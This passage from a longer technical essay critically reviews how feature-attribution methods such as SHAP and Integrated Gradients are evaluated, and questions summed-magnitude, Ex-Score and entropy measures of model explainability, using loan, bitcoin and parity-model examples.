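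Other researchers got similar results for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), pixels were removed according to rankings from Deep SHAP or Integrated Gradients, and with either method accuracy didn't drop until 70% were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for Integrated Gradients, but notes that the method still satisfies completeness and sensitivity. Both papers promote rival methods, so the researchers had some interest in this outcome.

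One objection to ROAR is that the retrained model isn't the model the attributions describe. Suppose the original model uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. A correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. After we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score. This matters for images because neighbouring pixels are often near-copies of each other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the copies are removed.

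ROAR also gives blurry attributions better scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a bird dataset in two ways that didn't depend on the model. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they had removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they had removed one random rectangle of the same area. They then blurred attribution maps from several methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems.

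The poor results for Integrated Gradients may therefore be partly due to its speckled attribution maps. But randomly scattered pixels are about as speckled as a map can be, so speckling alone doesn't explain why Integrated Gradients did no better than random pixels.

The values used to replace removed features also affect the results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests changed with the replacement value. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that a suitable choice of how to alter the features would give SHAP or LIME a perfect score by design. SHAP averages the effects of removing features, so a test that removes them in the same way partly compares SHAP with itself.

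### Planting the right answer

Researchers who build the model or the data themselves can compare attributions with known correct ones, but for a model it is easy to misidentify the correct attributions. Rawal and colleagues criticise benchmarks that use a linear model's weights as the correct attributions for every input. The loan formula has weights of 0.04 for income, −0.10 for debt and 0.20 for years in the job, so the order by size of weight is years, debt, income. Against the average applicant, the first applicant's attributions are +1.2 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.6 for years. Their order by size is the reverse, so they would fail the test even though they are correct.

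Rawal and colleagues propose checking whether the top-ranked features are enough to predict the model's output. They find the most similar cases in the dataset, judged by those features alone, and check whether the model's predictions for them match. This avoids running the model on artificial inputs. But the test can't distinguish a feature the model uses from an exact copy the model ignores, because both predict the output equally well.

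In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) use planted data to test whether SHAP and LIME reveal how features relate to the real outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and not just to the model's prediction of it. They also reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME substantively, and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. One paper used SHAP scores to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to infer what makes hotel guests satisfied.

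Wang and colleagues simulated datasets with known relationships, trained models on them, and checked whether explanations of the models got the direction of each feature's effect right and ranked the features by their true importance. The explanations looked reasonable on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. Interactions and other kinds of complexity had little practical effect.

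Equally accurate models could also have quite different explanations, so one practical check is to train several such models and compare their attributions. Wang and colleagues found that agreement among the attributions was a good sign that they matched the data, and was much more informative than agreement among the predictions. They recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about the data and more rigorous methods to test them.

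These results do not show that SHAP misdescribes the models. If only income affects repayment but a lender's model relies on mortgage size, a faithful attribution credits mortgage size, and Wang and colleagues' tests would count that as an error.

### Tests on language models

Removal tests also exist for text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes one for language models that removes 5% of the words or word pieces at a time and records how often the predicted class changes. Much recent work instead attributes outputs to components inside the model. Researchers can then change a component's activation (the number or vector it produces) and measure the effect directly.

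Some of these results favour Integrated Gradients. *From What to How* (2025) also used deletion and insertion, applying them to the internal components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Integrated Gradients was among the gradient-based methods that did best overall at finding the important components.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder comparison on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt in the benchmark is paired with a similar prompt that has a different correct answer. The test leaves the top-ranked components unchanged, replaces the activations of all the others with those from the paired prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains. It repeats this with different shares of the components left unchanged, from 0.1% to 100%.

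Arora and colleagues' own method trains a ranking to preserve that preference, keeping a different number of components at each training step. It significantly outperformed every method they compared it with, including Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients. They also prove that one training step gives, on average, a version of the Integrated Gradients scores, so further training improves on those scores.

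The comparison slightly favoured the learned method, which trains on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Arora and colleagues also point out flaws in the benchmark's score, such as that values above 100% can inflate it and that a random ranking earns about 0.25. Still, the result shows that some rankings identify the effective components better than Integrated Gradients does. Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended optimising directly for the task in question, as the learned method does.

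### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) is the most detailed test of SHAP inside a language model, though it is small. It studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations that people can often interpret. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for layer 7 of the model.

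The experiment had three steps:

1. Xie and Al-Moubayed fed sentences from film reviews to the language model and trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a review was positive. They made one linear probe, with an accuracy of 76%, and one small neural network, with 74%.
2. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods to attribute each probe's output to the features, and averaged the attributions over 2,000 sentences.
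3. They went back to the language model, increased one feature at a time at the last word of the sentence, and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

A faithful ranking, in their sense, should predict both the size and the direction of these changes. The table gives the rank correlations for the 116 features they tested, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

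| Probe | Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and Integrated Gradients (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP partly predicted the size of the effects but not their direction. Even for size, a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. The correlations with size are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The paper reports four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, which slightly overstates the evidence. The eight tests apply four methods to two measures, and three of the four methods are the same calculation under different names. Counting those three as one method leaves two significant results out of four. In repeated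 draws of only 20 features, no result remained significant after the correction.

The failure on direction probably comes more from the averaging than from SHAP. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the feature's average over the 2,000 test sentences and its average over 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. The probe's weights don't have this problem, which may be why they predicted direction much better. For single sentences, SHAP's correlation with direction was weakly positive, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, counting only active features.

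Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP by making known changes to the text. They added a clause like "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from others, and noted which features changed. After an insertion, a randomly chosen changed feature had a higher SHAP score than an unchanged one 79% of the time. After a deletion, the figure was 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so no single one stands out.

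The main limitation is that the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure effects in the language model. A feature can help the probe predict sentiment even if the language model never uses it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". For the linear probe the SHAP scores are exact, so the mismatch can't come from errors in computing them. The study is decent evidence against using a probe's attributions to find out what drives a language model. It doesn't show that SHAP describes the probe badly, and it tested only one layer, one task and one old model, so it provides little evidence about SHAP on language models in general.

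### When methods disagree

A user who can't run any of these tests might compare several attribution methods on the same prediction and trust what they agree on. Krishna and colleagues defined measures for comparing two lists of attributions, such as the share of top features that appear in both lists and the share that also have the same sign or rank.

Rawal and colleagues give an example in which four methods produced conflicting explanations of a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Plain gradients ranked a measure of family history first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index against the prediction, but LIME and Integrated Gradients counted it in favour. A doctor would draw opposite conclusions about the patient's weight from SHAP and from Integrated Gradients.

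When the methods conflict like this, at most one of them answers the doctor's question. The conflict doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because they may use different references or divide interactions differently.

Attribution methods can agree with each other without being correct. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment with the neural-network probe, the rank correlation between SHAP and Integrated Gradients was 0.62, more than twice their correlation with the size of the measured effects. With the linear probe they agreed perfectly, but only because their formulas are the same in that case. Methods that share a formula, a reference or a set of artificial inputs also tend to share errors. Rawal and colleagues warn that someone can alter a model's attributions without changing its predictions.

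### Errors in scores computed from attributions

Errors in attributions carry over to any score computed from them, and taking absolute values can make them worse. Suppose a model doesn't use 100 of its features, but estimation error gives half of them an attribution of +0.01 and the other half −0.01. These errors cancel in the ordinary total but add 1 to the summed magnitude. They also make the attribution look more spread out than it is, which generally raises the entropy. Averaging the score over many inputs doesn't fix this, because absolute values can't cancel.

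The choice of method can matter even when there are no errors. In the earlier example of the minimum of two features, Integrated Gradients gave all the credit to one feature and the Shapley value split it equally. A measure of concentration would give the first explanation the highest possible score for simplicity and the second the lowest, even though the model and input are the same. A bank that wants to compare two credit models this way would at least have to use the same method and reference for both.

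## Summed attribution magnitude as an explainability score

Suppose the bank uses the same method, reference and units for both credit models, and computes every attribution exactly. The simplest way to turn a model's attribution vectors into one number is to add up their entries.

### Adding up attributions

For one prediction with attributions φ₁ to φₙ, there are two obvious totals:

signed sum = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

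summed magnitude = |φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|

Here are both for three applicants under the original loan formula, with the average applicant as the baseline:

| Applicant (income, debt, years) | Income | Debt | Years in job | Signed sum | Summed magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (80, 20, 2) | +1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |
| Second (80, 10, 5) | +1.2 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third (30, 15, 10) | −0.8 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
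| Average absolute value | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 2.10 |

The model's score would be 2.10, the average summed magnitude. Averaging the signed sums instead wouldn't work, because if the background distribution is the same dataset, the result is the average output minus itself, which is zero for every model.

The case for treating 2.10 as a measure of explainability goes roughly like this:

1. An attribution is the amount of the output that a feature explains.
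2. The total of the attributions is therefore the amount of the output that is explained.
3. The more of its output is explained, the more explainable the model is.

The argument uses "explain" in two senses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain an output in the sense that they divide its difference from the reference output among the input features. Step 1 is fine in that sense, given a reference and a rule for sharing out interactions. But in step 3, "explained" has to mean that somebody understands the model better, and neither of the first two steps is about understanding.

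### What the signed sum measures

By completeness, the signed sum of the attributions equals the model's output on the input minus its output on the reference. A formula with three weights and a network with a billion therefore have the same signed sum if their outputs agree on both the input and the reference. Running the model on both and subtracting gives this number without an attribution method. For a background distribution, the reference output is the average of the model's outputs over many reference inputs.

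"The amount explained" is 100% for every model if it means a share of the gap between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, and it is the size of that gap if it means an absolute amount. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which explains text classifiers word by word, follows the usual advice to choose a baseline whose output is close to zero. The signed sum is then approximately the classifier's score for the text, so comparing models by it would favor more confident models.

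### What absolute values add

The summed magnitude can't be smaller than the gap between the output and the reference output, and it is larger only if some attributions have opposite signs. If the positive attributions add up to P and the negative ones to −N, the gap is |P − N| and the summed magnitude is P + N, which exceeds the gap by twice the smaller of P and N. For the first applicant, P is 1.2 and N is 1.6, so the gap is 0.4 and the summed magnitude is 0.4 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.8.

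In the extreme case, positive and negative attributions cancel completely. For the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the attributions are +10 and −10, so the signed sum is 0 and the summed magnitude is 20.

The summed magnitude of 20 is informative because it reflects two strong effects that the output alone doesn't show. But it also depends on how the developer represents the input. If the developer replaces the two features with their difference, d = x₁ − x₂, the model becomes f = 10d, which makes the same predictions and is simpler to describe. At d = 0 the only attribution is 0, so the summed magnitude falls from 20 to 0.

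When all nonzero attributions have the same sign, the summed magnitude equals the size of the gap, so it has the same problem as the signed sum. The average model and the parity model from the introduction make a good test because the average model only adds the features' separate effects, while the parity model depends entirely on interactions between features. We can compute SHAP scores for both, using a background distribution in which all eight possible inputs are equally likely.

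In the average model, each feature contributes (xᵢ − 1/2) / 3, which is +1/6 or −1/6. In the parity model, knowing one or two features leaves the average output at 1/2, and only the last feature to become known changes it, by 1/2 up or down. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so it also gets +1/6 or −1/6. The summed magnitude is 1/2 for both models on every input. From these attributions, a user can tell that each feature adds the same amount in the average model, but not which way any feature will push the parity model's next prediction.

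### Rescaling and constant models

With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, attributions scale with the logits, as in the earlier example of the doubled loan formula. If the lender multiplies its whole formula by 10, the first applicant's logit goes from −0.4 to −4 and her summed magnitude from 2.8 to 28. The lender approves anyone with a logit above 0, so it still approves the same people. It also ranks applicants in the same order.

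Only the predicted probabilities change. Her probability falls from 40% to about 2%, so the rescaled model is much more confident, and probably overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident classifiers, divides all the logits by a constant. A bank that used it to get better-calibrated probabilities would lower its explainability score.

Attributing the logit is common. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), for example, does so because the logistic function flattens the gradients of the probability. Attributing the probability instead wouldn't remove the problem. Multiplying the formula by 10 moves the first applicant's probability from 10 percentage points below the average applicant's to 48 points below, and the summed magnitude must be at least as large as that gap.

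A model that gives every applicant the same score is the opposite case. All its attributions are zero under any reference, so its summed magnitude is zero, the lowest possible value, even though one sentence can fully explain the model. The second applicant in the table is a milder example, with both the simplest explanation and the lowest summed magnitude of the three.

An obvious fix is to divide by a quantity on the same scale. Dividing each attribution by the summed magnitude makes the total 1 for every model, so models then differ only in how their attributions are spread, which is what entropy scores measure. The alternative is to divide by how much the real outcomes vary.

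### Shapley–Lorenz values and the Ex-Score

Giudici and Raffinetti (2020), in *Shapley-Lorenz eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, object to summing ordinary Shapley values over many predictions because positive and negative values cancel, a few unusual cases can dominate, and the total has no natural scale. In their example, a linear regression predicts the price of bitcoin from the S&P 500 share index, gold and oil. The summed Shapley values are about −96,000, +60,000 and −43,000, and they would be a hundred times larger if the price were in cents.

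Their alternative replaces the prediction in the Shapley formula with the spread of a whole set of predictions. They measure the spread with the Lorenz zonoid (LZ), which for a single variable is the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if all the values are equal, and 0.25 for the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. A feature's Shapley–Lorenz value (SL) is its Shapley value in the game

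v(S) = LZ(predictions of a model that uses only the features in S).

Giudici and Raffinetti, in *Sustainable, Accurate, Fair and Explainable Machine Learning Models*, turn these values into an explainability score for the model, alongside one for accuracy:

Ex-Score = (SL₁ + SL₂ + … + SL_K) / LZ(actual outcomes)

Ac-Score = LZ(predictions) / LZ(actual outcomes)

They compute the Ac-Score on a test set, with whatever features remain after a selection step.

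The papers don't work out the sum in the Ex-Score, but completeness gives it immediately. The Shapley–Lorenz values must add up to v(all features) − v(no features). A model without features predicts the same value every time, so its predictions have no spread and v(no features) is 0. The 2020 paper's formulas for three features make the same assumption. The sum is therefore the Lorenz zonoid of the full model's predictions, and

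Ex-Score = LZ(predictions) / LZ(actual outcomes).

This is the formula for the Ac-Score, so a model's explainability score and accuracy score are the same number when they are computed on the same data and features. The Shapley calculation only divides that number among the features, and adding the shares back together loses the information about how it was divided.

The ratio isn't a very good measure of accuracy either, because it compares only the spread of the predictions with the spread of the outcomes. If the outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model predicts 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ratio is a perfect 1. This can't happen with a least-squares linear regression on its own training data, where widely spread predictions require a good fit, but neural networks have no such guarantee. Dividing by the spread of the outcomes makes the score independent of units, but an overconfident model can still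 score higher, since moving every prediction 50% further from the average raises the ratio by 50%.

### The bitcoin examples

Giudici and Raffinetti illustrate the score with a neural network that predicts bitcoin's daily return from the returns on gold, the S&P 500, oil and two exchange rates. The Shapley–Lorenz values in their chart are 0.35 for gold, 0.11 for the S&P 500, and 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 for the other three, about 0.57 in total. They then repeat the analysis with a yes/no target made by splitting the returns at zero. Gold still has the highest value, at 0.17, oil is second, and the total is about 0.32.

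It isn't entirely clear that these totals are Ex-Scores, because the paper doesn't report the Lorenz zonoid of the outcomes or state whether the charted values have already been divided by it. A later paper from the group describes gold's 0.35 as about 35% of the variation in bitcoin prices, which suggests that they have. If they haven't, the totals are hard to interpret, because returns can be negative and their average can be close to zero. For returns of −2%, −1%, 1% and 3%, the formula gives a Lorenz zonoid of 4.25, although a Gini coefficient should lie between 0 and 1.

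If these values are Ex-Scores, the score fell by almost half when the researchers changed what the network had to predict but kept the same features and kind of model. By the derivation above, this means the network's predictions varied less relative to the outcomes with the new target. That gives no reason to think that people would find the second network harder to understand.

The later paper makes more use of the score. Giudici, Piergallini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence methods for financial time series*, compare five networks that predict bitcoin's price:

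| Network | Uses bitcoin's past prices | Ac-Score | Ex-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | no | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| MLP | no | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| NNAR | yes | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| GRU | yes | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | yes | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier days, and the other three models are simpler. Giudici and colleagues conclude that the recurrent networks are more accurate but less explainable, and that the choice depends on whether a user cares more about accuracy or explainability.

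The two scores are fairly close for the RBF and the MLP, as they should be if both are the same ratio. The remaining difference may arise because the Ex-Score uses all the data and the Ac-Score uses only the test set.

For the other three networks, the scores differ mainly because the Ex-Score counts only the five outside prices, not bitcoin's own past prices. If it counted every input, completeness would bring the GRU's score close to 0.89 and the LSTM's close to 0.82. These two networks, now ranked least explainable, would then rank as the most explainable. So the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in this table comes from the choice of which features to count.

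The researchers give much the same reason for the low scores, that the recurrent networks rely more on bitcoin's past. This is a reasonable finding about bitcoin, since it suggests that gold and shares add little once yesterday's price is known. But the Ex-Score is a poor measure of explainability, because the forecast "tomorrow's price will equal today's" is easy to explain and would score 0, since it uses no outside prices.

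The LSTM's five published values add up to 0.14, not 0.11, although this doesn't change the ranking. The NNAR's values appear as absolute values, but Shapley–Lorenz values can be negative for nonlinear models, according to the paper. If any were negative, the NNAR's total is a sum of magnitudes and may be larger than the true ratio.

### The case for linking accuracy and explainability

Giudici and Raffinetti deliberately tie explainability to accuracy. Ordinary Shapley values show which features move a model's predictions, but not whether those features make those predictions more accurate. A feature can matter for most individual predictions and still be left out of the most accurate model. Giudici and Raffinetti want a single criterion for explainability and accuracy, which would help developers drop features that contribute little and which regulators could use in certification.

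This is a good argument for looking at each feature's Shapley–Lorenz value, but not for adding the values up. A lender has good reason to ask whether a feature improves its predictions, and if the goal is to learn why people default, explaining a model that can't predict defaults won't help much. But the lender could read the total directly from the model's accuracy.

The sum also conflicts with the researchers' description of their feature selection as a way to increase explainability through parsimony. In the first bitcoin example, the selection kept only gold and the S&P 500. For nested linear models, removing a feature can never increase the spread of the predictions, so it can never raise the Ex-Score. For neural networks, this holds only approximately.

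Giudici and colleagues also define a model as explainable if at least one input significantly affects its output. Almost every trained model would meet this definition, including the parity model.

### What the later SAFE metrics changed

The Ex-Score belongs to a framework called SAFE, which originally stood for sustainable, accurate, fair and explainable. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a later version built on Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA), which measures how well the predictions put the real outcomes in order. Giudici explains in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that RGA is 1 for a perfect order, 0.5 for random predictions and 0 for a reversed order. With RGA, predicting 4, 3, 2 and 1 for outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 now gets the worst score instead of the best.

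The new explainability metric, Rank Graduation Explainability (RGE), measures how much the order of a model's predictions changes when a particular feature is removed. Multiplying the predictions by a positive constant doesn't affect RGE. Each feature or group of features also gets its own value, so the score no longer depends on a sum over all of them. The 2025 paper points out that a metric based on order misses changes in the predictions that leave the order intact. It proposes a version based on R², the share of variance explained, for models that predict quantities.

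These scores are useful as measures of importance, but calling them "explainability" is misleading. Giudici's slides include a report written by AI agents about a model whose features include gender, race and loan purpose. Gender has the highest explainability, at 0.1673, and race the lowest, at 0.0001. According to the agents, the low value indicates "a lack of understanding of the influence of this feature". In fact, it clearly indicates that leaving out race hardly changes the predictions, though other features may still carry information about race. A compliance officer who believed the agents would look for a problem with race and might be reassured about gender, the feature that deserves attention.

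The SAFE metrics can still give a single number for the whole model. The Python package for them, safeai, has one function for the RGE of a pair of predictions and others for an RGE curve and a score based on the area under a curve. *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, by Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti, mentions a 2026 paper that combines the SAFE metrics into one measurement. The OECD catalogue's entry for SAFE describes explainability "in terms of human understanding and oversight", but computing the Ex-Score or RGE doesn't involve people.

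Few researchers outside this group seem to have published a sum of SHAP or Integrated Gradients magnitudes over all features as a measure of explainability. Researchers routinely average absolute attributions, but they usually keep a separate average for each feature.

### Ranking features within one model

The separate averages are the legitimate use of summed magnitudes. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the standard formula for SHAP scores:

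importance of feature i = (1/N) × Σ |φᵢ(x)|, summed over the N inputs x.

In the loan table, averaging the absolute attributions ranks income first with 1.07, then years in the job with 0.53 and debt with 0.50. Absolute values make sense here because income raises two applicants' scores and lowers the third's, so a signed average would hide part of its effect. Multiplying the formula by 10 multiplies all three averages by 10, so the ranking stays the same.

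*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) is a careful recent example. It computes SHAP scores for several kinds of model, using the same software method and background data for each, and always explains the predicted probability of transplantation. It lists each model's ten most important features, with a confidence interval for each feature's average score based on 2,000 random resamplings of the test set. Readers can therefore see which differences in rank might be due to the choice of test cases, but not how much the ranking would change if the researchers retrained the models.

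*Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls these averages "makeshift". A feature that moves every applicant's score by 0.1 points has the same average as one that moves the scores of one applicant in a hundred by 10 points and the rest not at all. A lender would want to know about the second feature, but would have to look at individual attributions to find it.

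## Entropy and other measures of concentration

The alternative to a total is a measure of concentration, which describes how far a few features dominate the attributions, whatever their overall size.

### The measures on one small vector

The first loan applicant had attributions of +1.2 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.6 for years in the job. The magnitudes sum to 2.8, so the shares pᵢ = |φᵢ| / 2.8 are 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21.

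The best-known measure is attribution entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if one feature accounts for the whole total, and it is highest, at ln n, if all n features have equal shares. The applicant's entropy is 1.06, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The number e^H is easier to interpret because it gives the equivalent number of equally important features, here 2.9. Some researchers instead compare the entropy with its maximum, using either the entropy ratio H / ln n, which is 0.97 here, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, ln n − H, which is 0.04.

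The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between the shares:

G = Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / (2n), summed over all ordered pairs of features.

The measure rises with concentration, from 0 when all n features have equal shares to 1 − 1/n when one feature has the entire total. The applicant's value is 0.14, and the maximum for three features is 0.67.

The L1/L2 ratio divides the summed magnitude by the root of the summed squares:

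L1/L2 = Σ |φᵢ| / √(Σ φᵢ²)

It is 1 for a single feature and √n for equal shares. Here it is 1.67, close to √3 ≈ 1.73.

Another measure is the smallest fraction of the features that together account for a set percentage of the total importance, often 80%. Income and debt together account for 78.6%, so all three features are needed to reach 80% for this applicant. With a threshold of 75%, two would be enough.

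The crudest measure is a count of features. According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the size of a feature attribution is typically the number of relevant features. *Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations* (Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt, 2022) proposes two metrics, SHAP Length and SHAP Interaction Length, which tie a model's understandability to the complexity of its SHAP explanations. If length means the number of features with a nonzero score, the first applicant's explanation has a length of 3.

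Effective complexity needs the model as well as the attributions. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, rank the features by absolute attribution, hold the top k at their actual values and let the others vary. The effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps the expected error below a tolerance ε:

k* = smallest k such that E[ loss( f(x), f(top k features fixed, others varying) ) ] < ε

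For simplicity, the features that aren't fixed take the average applicant's values. With only income fixed, the applicant's score is +1.2 instead of −0.4, and with income and debt fixed it is +0.2. If an error of up to 1 point is acceptable, her effective complexity is 2. But the lender approves anyone with a score above 0, so if the decision must stay the same, her effective complexity is 3.

Here are the measures for her and for the second applicant, whose debt and time in the job were average:

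| Measure | First applicant (+1.2, −1.0, −0.6) | Second applicant (+1.2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.06 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| L1/L2 ratio | 1.67 | 1 |
| Smallest share of features holding 80% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Features with a nonzero attribution | 3 | 1 |
| Effective complexity, within 1 point | 2 | 1 |

The second explanation is simpler by all of these measures, and most people would probably agree. The measures that use shares are undefined for a model that gives every applicant the same score, because each share is then 0/0.

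### From a simple explanation to an explainable model

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy to measure the complexity of a single explanation, and they want it low because people can't process a lot of information at once.

In *Local and Global Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Predictions*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) apply the same formula to a whole model. Their Global Feature Importance Spread converts each feature's importance value into a share of the total, then measures the spread of the shares with the entropy ratio, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Gini coefficient. In their experiments the values come from permutation importance, which is the rise in prediction error after shuffling one feature's values, but the formula also works with averaged SHAP scores. They explicitly assume that lower entropy indicates a more explainable model. Their measure is the entropy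 metric in the OECD's unvetted catalogue.

Other papers take the same step less explicitly. *Multi-Scale Harmonic Encoding for Feature-Wise Graph Message Passing* (2025) says that earlier work used the Gini index and entropy to assess the sparsity and complexity of explanations, then uses both to evaluate the interpretability of its models.

The case for the step is reasonable. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez cite research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people generally preferred simple, broad explanations. Covert and colleagues mention a user study in which SHAP plots demanded more mental effort than simpler explanations did. Also, if a model depends on only one feature, a single curve describes it completely, while nobody can draw a function of fifty features. An auditor of that model also has only one column of data to check for errors or legal problems.

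This argument holds only if low entropy means that the model depends on few features, and if the model uses those features in a simple way.

### What the scores did in experiments

Munoz and colleagues tested their metrics on six models that predict defaults from 67 variables about 1,000 German bank customers. One of their other metrics checks how often a decision tree with only three levels can reproduce a model's classifications. The results for three of the measures were:

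| Model | Entropy ratio | Share of features holding 80% | Agreement with a three-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 27% | 80% |
| AdaBoost | 78% | 29% | 78% |
| Decision tree | 75% | 24% | 72% |
| Neural network | 71% | 26% | 99% |
| Support vector classifier | 32% | 3% | 72% |
| Nearest neighbours | 23% | 2% | 79% |

Logistic regression is the least explainable of the six models by entropy, and nearest neighbours is the most. Munoz and colleagues accept this ranking, arguing that a reader of the logistic regression has more variables to disentangle. But earlier in the paper they name linear regression and small decision trees as models that are straightforward to explain. Anyone with the logistic regression's 67 weights can work out a prediction by hand. The nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar past customers, so working out its prediction by hand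 requires the whole dataset.

Differences in units are a likely reason for the nearest-neighbour result. The model measures similarity by distance, so unless someone rescales the data, a loan amount in the thousands far outweighs every column of zeros and ones. The low entropy would then reflect careless data preparation.

The neural network is the easiest model to imitate with simple rules, though its feature importance is spread almost as widely as the decision tree's. Its 99% score may be weak evidence of simplicity, because a network that gives nearly everyone the same classification would also be easy to imitate. Still, two metrics from the same paper give different results for which model is simplest.

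On a second dataset, of 414 house sales, the entropy ratio was 14% for the neural network, 37% for the linear model and 86% for the decision tree. The paper also reports that 0% of the network's features hold 80% of the importance. This is impossible, and the error comes from the published formula, which counts one feature too few.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used their measure, effective complexity, to compare attribution methods on a fixed model. In one experiment, a network sorted news excerpts by topic. For an excerpt about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea, all three methods gave nonzero attributions to 25 words, but the effective complexity was 17 for plain gradients, 13 for gradients times the input, and 6 for Integrated Gradients. They then kept only that many of each method's top words and replaced the rest with random ones. The network still predicted the same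 topic 77%, 75% and 76% of the time, respectively, so the six words that Integrated Gradients picked preserved the prediction about as well as the 17 that plain gradients picked.

That is decent evidence, though from a single excerpt, that effective complexity finds short lists that are good enough. It is also evidence against using effective complexity to grade models, since its value was 6, 13 and 17 for the same network and excerpt.

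A high value can even come from a bad ranking. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also explained a known formula with six variables, two of which do nothing:

f = (2/3) e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

At the chosen point, x₃ is 0.99. The sum of the last two terms then stays between 0 and about 0.17 whatever x₂ is, while the exponential term is about 1.37, so a reader can ignore x₂. Plain gradients had an effective complexity of 3. Integrated Gradients ranked x₀ below both x₂ and x₃, so it needed all 4 active variables, and random attributions needed all 6 variables.

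Bhatt and colleagues deliberately lowered the entropy of an explanation by combining several methods, without changing the network that classified the digit. For an image of a handwritten 4, the lowest entropy from any single method was 3.69, and the combined explanation had an entropy of 3.21. This is like going from 40 equally important pixels to 25.

An even simpler way to lower the entropy is to attribute the whole difference from the baseline to the first feature in the list. This satisfies completeness and gives an entropy of 0 for every model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. Concentration scores don't test whether an explanation matches the model's decision process.

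### Two models that no magnitude can tell apart

The average model and the parity model had the same summed magnitude with three inputs. Even with correct attributions and a fixed method, they also get the same score with any number of inputs and any measure of concentration.

If a model outputs the average of d independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the SHAP score of input i is (xᵢ − 1/2) / d, which is +1/(2d) when xᵢ = 1 and −1/(2d) when xᵢ = 0.

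In the parity model, only the last input to become known changes the expected output, raising or lowering it by 1/2. Each input comes last in 1/d of the orders, so its score is also +1/(2d) or −1/(2d).

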